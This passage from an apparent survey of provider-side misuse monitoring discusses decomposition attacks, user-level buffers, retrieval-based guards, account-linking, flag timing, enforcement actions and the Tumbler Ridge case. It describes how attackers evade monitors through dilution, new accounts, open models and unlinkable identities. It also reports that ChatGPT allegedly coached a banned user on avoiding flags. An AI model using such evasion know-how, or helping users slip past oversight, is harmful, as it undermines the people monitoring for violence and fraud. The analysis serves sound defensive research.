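- A buffer contains the user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. A classifier scores every prompt, the monitor keeps the 30 with the highest scores, and a language model reads those 30 together to judge the user.

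The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard. The buffer therefore seems to help much more when the model can reason about what the prompts have in common. It also adds little overhead, since it stores a few prompts for each user and needs one extra call to the judge.

The buffer relies on harmful pieces looking at least slightly more suspicious than the user's other questions. The question about holograms would probably stay in it for a long time. The question about photographing a listing looks so ordinary that it could drop out, in which case the judge would never connect the two. The buffer also distorts the judge's view of people with unusual jobs. If a pharmacist asks 400 questions in a month, the judge may see only the 30 about overdoses.

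Brown and colleagues also set the thresholds so that each monitor caught 90% of harmful cases, then measured precision. When one in ten of an attacker's prompts was harmful, precision was 15.6% for the classifier that read single prompts and 18.7% for the buffer. When one in 1,000 was harmful, precision was 0.3% for the classifier and 13.9% for the buffer. Much of the gap arises because the classifier flags prompts while the buffer flags users. When an attacker sends more innocent prompts, harmful prompts become a smaller share of the total, but the number of attackers stays the same.

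The buffer's steady precision is still an advantage, because an attacker can't reduce it as easily through dilution. But about six in seven of its flags were wrong, and attackers are presumably much rarer in real traffic than in the test. The "false-positive rate" that the paper lists beside each precision is one minus the precision, so it doesn't show how many harmless users the monitor would flag.

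### Searching for questions with the same purpose

Liao and colleagues start from the content of the questions, so their defence can connect sessions that share no identifier. The provider keeps a bank $\mathcal{B}$ of past questions together with their embeddings. When a new question $q_t$ arrives, the defence works in three steps:

1. An encoder $f$ converts the question into an embedding.
2. The monitor compares this with the embeddings in the bank and fetches the $K$ closest questions.
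3. A guard model $G$ reads the new question together with those it fetched, works out what task they probably serve, and labels that task harmful or harmless.

In symbols,

$$\mathcal{N}_K(q_t) = \operatorname{TopK}_{q_j \in \mathcal{B}} \cos\big(f(q_t), f(q_j)\big), \qquad \hat y_t = G\big(q_t,\, \mathcal{N}_K(q_t)\big).$$

The cosine measures the similarity of two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. $\mathcal{N}_K(q_t)$ is the set of fetched questions, and $\hat y_t$ is the verdict.

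An ordinary encoder finds questions on the same subject, so it would probably miss the link between holograms and home printing. Liao and colleagues therefore retrained a small encoder, MiniLM, on questions from split-up tasks. They trained it to give questions from the same task similar embeddings and questions from different tasks dissimilar ones, and they call this intent-aligned retrieval.

To test the encoder, they used split tasks, both harmful and harmless, from the collection that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues built for their sequential monitor. They removed each question from the bank in turn and searched for the other pieces of its task. They measured recall@10, the share of those pieces that appear among the ten closest results. On questions that another model had reworded, the retrained encoder scored 0.649, while the best ordinary encoder, which is more than 25 times as large,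 scored 0.588. With the original wording, the retrained encoder scored 0.766 and the larger one 0.719. Training for the right kind of similarity evidently matters more than size here, although rewording still lowered the retrained encoder's score by about 12 percentage points.

The guard model caught more harmful tasks when it received more of the related questions. The table shows the results for two guard models on the reworded questions.

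| Past questions fetched | Llama 3.1 8B: recall | Llama 3.1 8B: precision | Qwen3-14B: recall | Qwen3-14B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 92.9% | 38.8% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 92.6% | 53.0% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 91.2% | 58.5% | 95.3% |

The larger guard model was more often right when it flagged something, but it missed many more harmful tasks. Better retrieval would have helped little. When Liao and colleagues gave Llama five questions known to come from the same task, its recall rose only to 77.5%. Most of the remaining errors therefore come from the guard model failing to recognise the task even when given the right questions.

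A real service has far more unrelated questions to search through. Liao and colleagues added the test questions to a bank of 50,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and checked whether the closest result came from the right task. With the retrained encoder, it did 95.7% of the time. This fell to 91% when they added the pieces of 24 other tasks, and to 77.2% when they added five questions for each test question that sounded similar but served a different goal. At this scale, similar-sounding questions were therefore a bigger problem than the number of questions, but a large provider would have to search a much bigger bank.

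The lookalikes reduced accuracy much more for harmful questions than for harmless ones. With both kinds of interference in the bank, the five encoders found the right task for 88% to 95.7% of harmless questions, but for only 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful ones, possibly because a disguised question resembles the innocent questions it imitates, so those come back first. The average of 77.2% hides this weakness on harmful questions, which the monitor is meant to catch. The test scored only the closest result and didn't run the guard model afterwards, so it doesn't show how many harmful tasks the complete system would miss.

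The operator also has to decide whose questions go into the bank. A bank limited to one account is easier to search, but the forger can evade it by using another account. The monitor can find his earlier questions under any account if the bank holds everyone's, but it may also retrieve questions from strangers. When a fan asks about printing a ticket, it could retrieve one stranger's question about holograms and another's about resale sites, and the guard model would treat all three as one plan.

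### Campaigns across many accounts

Companies have described several cases where they needed to compare sessions or accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers. The thief's requests arrive under a trusted company's identifier, so the identifier doesn't reveal the misuse. A record of the company's normal traffic helps because the thief's behaviour may not fit it. For example, an accounting firm's account suddenly scanning other organisations' networks at night would be a reason to check who is using it.

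Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over several sessions and accounts, so a monitor that discards each exchange after checking it can't detect the pattern. The argument is sound, but Anthropic is explaining its own need for the data. It doesn't say how many credentials were stolen or describe any individual case, and its announcement also promotes a product built around keeping records in storage the customer controls.

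The most detailed public figures concern model extraction, often called distillation. Developers legitimately distil their own models, but a competitor can use the method to copy a model's abilities without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges: more than 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek.

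The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also produce. They stood out because many accounts behaved alike. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt is unremarkable on its own, but it stands out when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow ability.

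The company combined this with evidence about where the traffic came from, comparing IP addresses (which show where a request enters the internet), request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the requests. In the DeepSeek campaign, it also found shared payment methods and synchronised timing. In the Moonshot campaign, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

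Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A sudden shift like this is useful evidence that accounts are linked, because thousands of independent customers are unlikely to switch at the same time.

These figures and attributions are Anthropic's own, and it used them in the same post to argue for chip export controls. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three companies had responded publicly. The accusation against DeepSeek has some outside support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

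Also in February 2026, Google reported a campaign against Gemini involving over 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce the model's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, and Android Authority reports that Google blocked the associated accounts. Google counted prompts, not accounts, so its figure gives little idea of how many accounts the attackers used.

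These cases are good evidence that providers can link accounts when a campaign is large and repetitive, but weaker evidence that they can link accounts used for decomposition. Someone copying a model needs a huge number of answers, and those requests leave a statistical pattern however many accounts they come from. The ticket forger needs only four answers, and if he asks each question from a different account, the provider has no volume or repetition to detect. Providers can also count only the campaigns they have found, so the number they missed is unknown.

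### When one person looks like several

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their defence fails if an attacker switches accounts, but point out that each new account takes effort and may need another payment method, and that the switching itself may look unusual. Stronger identity checks would make switching harder. These obstacles probably deter casual misuse, but they seem less likely to deter organised groups, given that Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

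A forger can also ask one company's chatbot about holograms and another's about printing, so that each company has only half of the record. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers. These can help them recognise the same infrastructure, but they don't provide a joint record of what one person has asked.

Openly released models leave an even larger gap, because anyone can run them on their own computer, where no provider reads the traffic. The more of a task an attacker can do this way, the fewer pieces any provider sees. In further tests by Brown and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the biology questions both alone and when it could send pieces to GPT-5, so even a perfect monitor on GPT-5 would not have lowered its score. Access to GPT-5 did raise Qwen2.5-72B's score from 68% to 78%. The researchers had defined the correct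 answers as those on which several strong models agreed, one of them a Qwen3 model, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's score.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves that some of these gaps cannot be closed by analysing requests more cleverly. It compares a forger who uses three accounts to ask about holograms, printing and barcodes, then combines the answers, with three strangers who never meet but ask the same questions in the same words at the same times. The provider sees the same thing in both cases, so any monitor that lets the strangers get answers must also let the forger get them.

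A better language model doesn't help, because the missing fact is what happens to the answers after they leave the service, and examining the answers doesn't reveal that. But the proof applies only to accounts with nothing to connect them. The campaigns that Anthropic described left shared payment methods and matching details, which a monitor can use to link the accounts.

Sun and colleagues also work out when a monitor can succeed despite this. If honest people who ask about holograms mostly use accounts they have had for years, while the attacker uses new ones, the monitor can be stricter with new accounts and annoy few honest users. If honest people also use new accounts, being stricter blocks them as often as it blocks the attacker. Even when account age does separate the two, the advantage disappears if the attacker can keep trying and learn from which requests get through. For any fixed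 low limit on wrongly blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of attempts grows.

The test used 91 tasks that need 365 separate pieces of functionality, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Each monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten monitors tested stopped the attacks within these limits, including one that was given the exact piece each request would provide. On kinds of task new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

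Sun and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for monitors. They included a task only if every piece was acceptable by itself, and they gave the attacker identities that the service could not connect. If one piece of a task is dangerous enough to withhold from everyone, a provider doesn't need to link accounts. Sun and colleagues conclude that defending against tasks made entirely of common pieces requires something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for each new identity or control over how people use the answers.

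### When several people look like one

Linking accounts more eagerly would catch more attackers, but it would also combine the histories of people who have nothing to do with each other. Shared accounts already do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 asks about any given ticket topic in a month, and that people choose their topics independently. If $n$ people share an identifier, the chance that their joint record contains all four topics is

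$$\big(1 - 0.999^{\,n}\big)^4.$$

| People sharing the identifier | Chance that the record contains all four topics |
|---|---|
| 1 | One in a trillion |
| 100 | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 97% |

An application with 5,000 users and no end-user identifiers would therefore almost always appear to be planning a ticket fraud, even if nobody had asked more than one of the questions. The single-user figure is lower than it would be in practice, because someone who asks about ticket holograms is more likely than others to ask about resale sites. But the figure still rises with $n$, so a threshold suited to one person is useless for a large organisation. Raising the threshold for organisations would make it easier for one harmful employee to go unnoticed.

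Weak links between accounts can lead a monitor to combine different people's conversations. Students in one hall of residence may share an IP address, and a family may share a payment card. A monitor that treats either as proof of a single user could combine one student's chemistry homework with another's questions about fireworks. Several independent signs are much stronger evidence, which is presumably why Anthropic relied on a combination.

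Resellers spread one customer's requests across many accounts and combine different customers' requests in the same account. Anthropic reports that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Each account could then contain a small part of the distillation campaign alongside requests from people who didn't know whose account they were using. If a monitor links all the accounts, it can reconstruct the campaign, but it also wrongly includes those customers in it.

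An operator can limit the harm from a mistaken link by keeping the original records separate and storing the reason for the link. If a reviewer later finds that two accounts shared only a university's IP address, she can undo the link without working out which question came from whom.

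## From a flag to an action

Suppose a monitor has connected the ticket forger's questions and flagged him. The provider could withhold the next answer, close his account, have someone read the record or report him to the police. If he already has everything he needs, withholding an answer won't stop him, but a report may still lead to his arrest. So the best action depends on when the flag comes as well as how strong the evidence is.

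### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues define a stretch of the conversation in which a flag is well timed. This harm window runs from the first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal:

$$W = [E,\; O_{\text{exec}}].$$

$E$ is the first message in which the model commits to anything harmful, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the message that completes the goal, usually a tool call. Both are messages from the model, because a harmful request does no damage until the model acts on it.

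One example is a simulated phishing attack with 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The model first commits to something harmful at message 25, commits to the overall goal at message 67, and completes it at message 68. The window for a useful flag therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 is too early because nothing in the conversation yet justifies an interruption, and a flag at message 71 is too late to prevent anything.

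The window is only a rough guide to how useful a flag is. A monitor gets the same credit for a flag at message 25 as for one at message 68, although the model takes several harmful steps in between. A flag at 68 prevents the last step only if the software holds the tool call until the monitor has scored it. The start of the window is also debatable. The model had already drafted the phishing email at message 14, and a flag there counts as early, though many operators would want it.

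### What a good score can hide

To test timing, Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some use the split-up tasks that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues had collected for their sequential monitor. Others contain a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads while working for an innocent user, such as an email. They also included harmless transcripts for comparison. An open model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages and simulated the results of most tool calls.

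They compared 17 monitor configurations, partly by AUC, the measure that Brown and colleagues used for single prompts. For whole transcripts, the calculation compares $M$, the highest score the monitor gives at any point:

$$\text{AUC} = P(M_{\text{harmful}} > M_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(M_{\text{harmful}} = M_{\text{harmless}}).$$

The second term counts ties as half. The formula doesn't depend on when the top score occurs. A monitor could give every phishing transcript a 9 at the last message and never give a harmless transcript more than 4. Its AUC would be 1, but it wouldn't stop any attacks. A monitor that gave the same 9 at message 1 would also have an AUC of 1.

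The table shows four of the monitors, all using Gemma 4. The percentages are the best each monitor could achieve while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor does | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: harmful transcripts flagged | Decomposition: first flag in the window | Injection: AUC | Injection: first flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the latest message and judges the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
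| Reads everything and judges what the tasks add up to | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Reads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Picks out suspicious quotes, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The second monitor did little better than guessing on injections because it scores the content of the conversation. The harmless injection transcripts contain the same malicious instruction as the harmful ones, but the agent declines to follow it. A monitor that reacts to the instruction gives both kinds of transcript a high score, and this one's false-positive rate never fell below 63%. The third monitor reads the same text but scores the agent's actions, which differ between the two.

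On decomposition, the monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four, and even the monitor with the best timing placed its first flag inside the window only half the time. Nearly all the badly timed flags came early, although a monitor could also have flagged late and still had a high AUC. Of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before the conversation contained anything harmful.

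Part of this problem comes from the scoring rule. The second monitor often flagged the user's request just before the agent acted on it. The rule counts such a flag as early, but the timing is excellent for an operator who wants to block the action. Allowing flags up to four messages before the window raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors compared. The table also overstates the monitors' performance in one respect, because the researchers picked the best thresholds after seeing the results. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the share of well-timed flags on decomposition by about 12 points on average.

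The start of each decomposition window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose it, and when a different model labelled 40 of the transcripts, the two models picked exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. The median window was only 10 messages long, so a disagreement of a few messages could change whether a flag counted. Monitors probably do tend to flag decomposition early, but the exact percentages depend heavily on the labels.

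An early flag is still useful if the response is mild. After the question about printing, a provider could watch the forger's conversation more closely without noticeably harming the fan. Closing the account at that point would punish the fan for asking two ordinary questions. A late flag may come with enough evidence for a ban. If the flag is for an injection, the provider should block the agent's action and leave the account alone, because the user is the victim.

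### What a provider can do

The table below lists the main actions, roughly from mild to severe. Human review is hard to place in this order because it usually changes nothing for the user, but it can lead to any of the other actions.

| Action | What the user experiences | What a mistake costs an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold an answer | One reply is missing or cut short | She has to ask differently or look elsewhere |
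| Hand over to a less capable model | A weaker reply | She gets worse help, perhaps without knowing it |
| Warn | A message about the rules | She feels accused |
| End the conversation | She can't continue that chat | She has to start again |
| Suspend the account | No access for a fixed time | She loses a day's work or more |
| Ban the account | No further access | She loses the service and perhaps her saved work |
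| Send to human review | Usually nothing | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Report to the authorities | Possibly a visit from the police | She faces an investigation or even arrest |

The inline classifiers described earlier withhold answers, which suits cases where one piece of information is dangerous and the user may be innocent. Switching to a less capable model is a softer option that would still give the fan some help with her ticket but give the forger less detail about holograms. This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that combining answers from smaller models produced less harmful results. But this withholds only information that the weaker model lacks, and a user who doesn't know about the switch may trust the answers too much.

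In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would combine a warning with a suspension when its systems flag attempts to get sexual material involving children, Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. ChatGPT removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. The warning explains the harm that such material causes, even when AI generates it, and points the user to specialist support. Repeated violations can bring longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police. The initial response is a minor penalty for a persistent offender, but it gives the company a record of the violation and the user a chance to stop.

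Ending a conversation does little to restrict the user. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes a feature that lets Claude end a chat after repeated harmful or abusive requests. The user can't send new messages in that chat but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message to continue from there. Anthropic developed the feature mainly because such exchanges might harm the model itself, which would explain why the feature doesn't restrict the user's account. Claude makes the decision, so this is closer to a refusal than to external monitoring. An external monitor could also end a chat, but unless it kept user-level state, it would have no record of that chat when the user started another.

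Closing a chat also removes an opportunity to calm someone down. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI seems to weigh this differently. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. The two policies may be compatible, since a fixation can last for months without any immediate danger, but a system that applies them must be able to distinguish persistent fixation from imminent risk.

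Bans are common for fraud and political manipulation. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. A banned user could return through another account. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says that it may also ban the user's other accounts and that it tries to stop the person from opening new ones.

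A provider can also alert someone other than the police. If a parent has linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its systems and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent gets only the information needed to support the teenager's safety and can't read the conversations.

### Reporting a user

OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material far more often than planned violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports from January to June 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes them to the police. Between July and September, the company made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence, according to Rijo. Adjusted for the length of each period, that is roughly 300 reports for every referral. The difference in the number of people involved is smaller because,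 according to OpenAI, several reports may concern the same user or image.

Part of the gap must come from how often people do these things, but the evidence also differs. An abusive image is illegal in itself, so a reviewer who confirms what it shows already has something worth reporting. Someone who describes a shooting may be writing a novel, venting anger or planning an attack, so a referral about violence is largely a prediction of what the person will do next.

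Rijo describes the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

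If the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators had the same problem as a classifier that reads only half of an exchange. A message can mean something different if it answers a question from the chatbot or continues a story the two were writing. Reporting the messages was still reasonable because a child's life may have been at stake, but reports like this should include the chatbot's replies.

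### Enough for a review, too little for a ban

The same flag can justify one action and be far too weak for another. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged user is planning harm, $B$ the benefit of acting if he is, and $C$ the cost of acting if he isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The values in this table are invented for suspected ticket fraud.

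| Action | Benefit if the user is a forger | Cost if the user is innocent | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 24-hour suspension | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Ban | 30 | 70 | 70% |

If one in five people who ask the four ticket questions is a forger, the provider should have someone read the conversation, but should not suspend or ban anyone based on the questions alone. Review helps the provider update the probability that the user is a forger before taking a more serious step, though it doesn't prevent fraud by itself. The probability may fall to 2% if the reviewer finds that the user described buying a second-hand ticket and wanting to pass it on, or rise to 95% if the user asked how to make twenty copies.

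A more serious harm justifies acting at a lower probability. If correctly reporting a planned shooting to the police did 1,000 units of good and mistakenly reporting someone did 100 units of harm, the provider should report anyone with more than about a 9% chance of planning one, even though a report is more drastic than a ban. The estimate of the good done has to account for the chance that the police can act on the information, which a provider may find very hard to judge.

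OpenAI uses human review before making most serious decisions. It says that when its automated systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff read the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or decide that the user has broken the rules. The company says it does this because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the person meant. Investigators assess a much smaller group of cases for the risk of real-world harm, using structured criteria and help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones.

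Review is particularly useful after a refusal. Pramod and colleagues made versions of their harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judge the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. Blocking achieves nothing in these cases because there is no harmful answer to block. A reviewer can see that the user obtained nothing and decide whether the attempt deserves a warning or was a clumsy question from someone with a good reason to ask.

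Users need a way to appeal because reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions and says it reviews the appeals "to confirm the outcome". Its post doesn't explain whether a new reviewer handles the appeal, how long it takes or how much of the evidence the user may see. If the fan doesn't know which messages caused the ban, she might not think to mention her second-hand ticket. But an explanation detailed enough to help her would also show the forger which question exposed him. A provider could reduce this conflict by telling users which rule they broke and which conversation was involved, while keeping the monitor's scores and thresholds secret.

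An appeal also can't repair every kind of mistake. A provider can restore a banned account, but a 24-hour suspension will probably have ended before anyone decides the appeal. If ChatGPT has removed a conversation, the user may no longer have the text she needs to defend herself. A successful appeal can't undo a police visit, so the most careful review should come before a provider refers someone to the police.

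### A flag before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, OPB reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The other six victims were five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Ten days later, news outlets reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

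In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then examined it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, the company banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

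Mother Jones (2026) writes that a group of OpenAI staff debated the second decision, whether to notify the police, and that company leaders decided the case fell short of the threshold. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them.

To ban the account, OpenAI had to establish that its user had broken a rule, which the messages themselves could show. To refer her to the police, it had to judge that she posed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Messages that clearly break a rule can still be weak evidence of that risk.

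OpenAI also told CityNews that it set the bar high because excessive enforcement can cause distress, for example when police arrive unannounced at someone's home, and raises privacy concerns. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would impose these harms on many innocent people if it reported every violent conversation. But the formula above also includes the benefit of stopping a killing, which is large enough to justify a referral even when the probability of one is fairly low. Requiring the danger to be imminent makes it harder to take that benefit into account, because someone may be planning an attack that is months away.

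#### The second account

After the ban, the attacker opened a second account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activities, but that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then shared the account with the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

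Whatever OpenAI's reviewers had learned in June 2025 was therefore of little use for judging the later conversations. A reviewer who knew about the first account might have read a new violent message differently. A ban can even leave the provider knowing less about a user, because someone who returns under an unrecognised identity starts with an empty record.

In September 2026, Mother Jones published more details in an article by its national affairs editor, Mark Follman, who said he had reviewed significant portions of the attacker's ChatGPT history. Vennavally-Rao (2026) summarises his findings in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*. The attacker reportedly used her second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier content and advised her on how to avoid another flag. It sometimes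 refused her violent requests, but she reportedly got around the refusals.

If this account is accurate, a message that openly described an earlier ban was strong evidence that a banned user had returned, and a better clue than anything in the wording of her later requests. The account also implies that the model was helping a user avoid the monitor meant to protect against her. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out that the article does not describe its sources, and OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions about it.

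One of those questions was whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. According to OPB, the company says it was unaware of the account until after the shooting, but an automated flag could have gone unread. If the systems never flagged the account, detection failed, and better monitoring of conversations might be the remedy. If they did flag it, the failure came later, in review or in the decision about what to do, and would call for quite different changes.

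Outsiders may eventually learn more. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its applications' interactions with the attacker, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the attacker's chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

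#### The new threshold

OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible. O'Leary writes that reviewers now recognize that someone may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. Under these criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. In the letter, OpenAI also promises direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks of its automated systems' thresholds for violence.

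The company began revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and so before the attack. The letter doesn't mention whether anyone applied the revised criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. When a provider changes its threshold, it could review its most serious old cases if it still has the records. Otherwise, the new rule protects only against people the monitor flags after the change.

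None of this establishes that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had the information about eight months before the attack, but the outcome would have depended on how they interpreted it and what they could do. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account shows only that its policy has changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, DW reports. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

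Courts may now decide how much responsibility a provider has after a flag. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI, and British Columbia has brought its own case in federal court in California. The province argues that the case belongs there because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have the same duty as a psychotherapist to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

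The comparison with a therapist only partly fits. A therapist knows the patient and can ask further questions before deciding how serious a threat is, while a provider's reviewer usually has only text from a stranger, some of which may be fiction. However, the reviewers in this case had taken the account seriously enough to debate calling the police, so the provider's knowledge was closer to a therapist's than it would be for a user whose messages nobody had read.

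It is too early to tell whether the new criteria work better. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with its roughly 200 referrals, and didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news reports about the Brazilian farmer and a cyberstalking case in Florida. It has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how often the police found a real danger, how often they visited someone harmless, and how many people were flagged but not referred and then committed violence.

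## What monitoring adds to the model's own refusals

When a model refuses a request and nothing else reads the exchange, only the user knows about it. A monitor can alert someone who can act. OpenAI's staff could debate calling the police in June 2025 only because an automated system had flagged the account to them. Providers and researchers also say that monitors can use information from earlier sessions, provide a second check, apply new rules quickly and compare users with each other. How much these abilities help depends on what the model's refusals miss.

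### What refusals miss

Liao and colleagues measured how often models refuse the individual parts of a harmful task. They split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and put all 3,000 questions to each of eight models. They classified each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or no refusal.

| Model | Refused outright | Refused in part | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
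| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |

Overall, the models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. That isn't a failure rate, because a program had rewritten the questions to look harmless, and a provider probably wants its model to answer many of them, like the one about photographing a ticket for a listing.

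An outright refusal hinders the attacker much more than a partial one. If refusals were spread evenly over the questions, GPT-5.2 would refuse at least one of the five pieces outright for $1 - 0.982^5 \approx 9\%$ of goals, and DeepSeek-Chat for about 44%. The real shares are probably lower, because refusals tend to cluster on the more alarming goals. The judges found the texts assembled from DeepSeek-Chat's answers comparatively less harmful, and Liao and colleagues think its outright refusals left too little to combine. GPT-5.2 held back part of its answer ten times as often as it refused outright, but the texts assembled from its answers were still among the more useful ones, so what it did provide was often enough for the attacker.

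Larger models in the same family generally refused more. Gemma 3 refused 1.9% of requests outright at its smallest size and 5.4% at its largest. But the larger models also gave better answers, which could be combined into more harmful results despite the extra refusals.

Providers often want partial refusals. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that Anthropic considers flat refusals rarely appropriate in subjects such as biology and cyber security, and that it recommends models help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details. For the fan with the second-hand ticket, the model would explain what a genuine hologram looks like but not how to reproduce one. This is sensible within a single conversation, but it gives out fragments by design. A provider that follows the advice has more reason to keep count of the fragments outside the model,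 because the model no longer withholds all of them.

### What memory contributes

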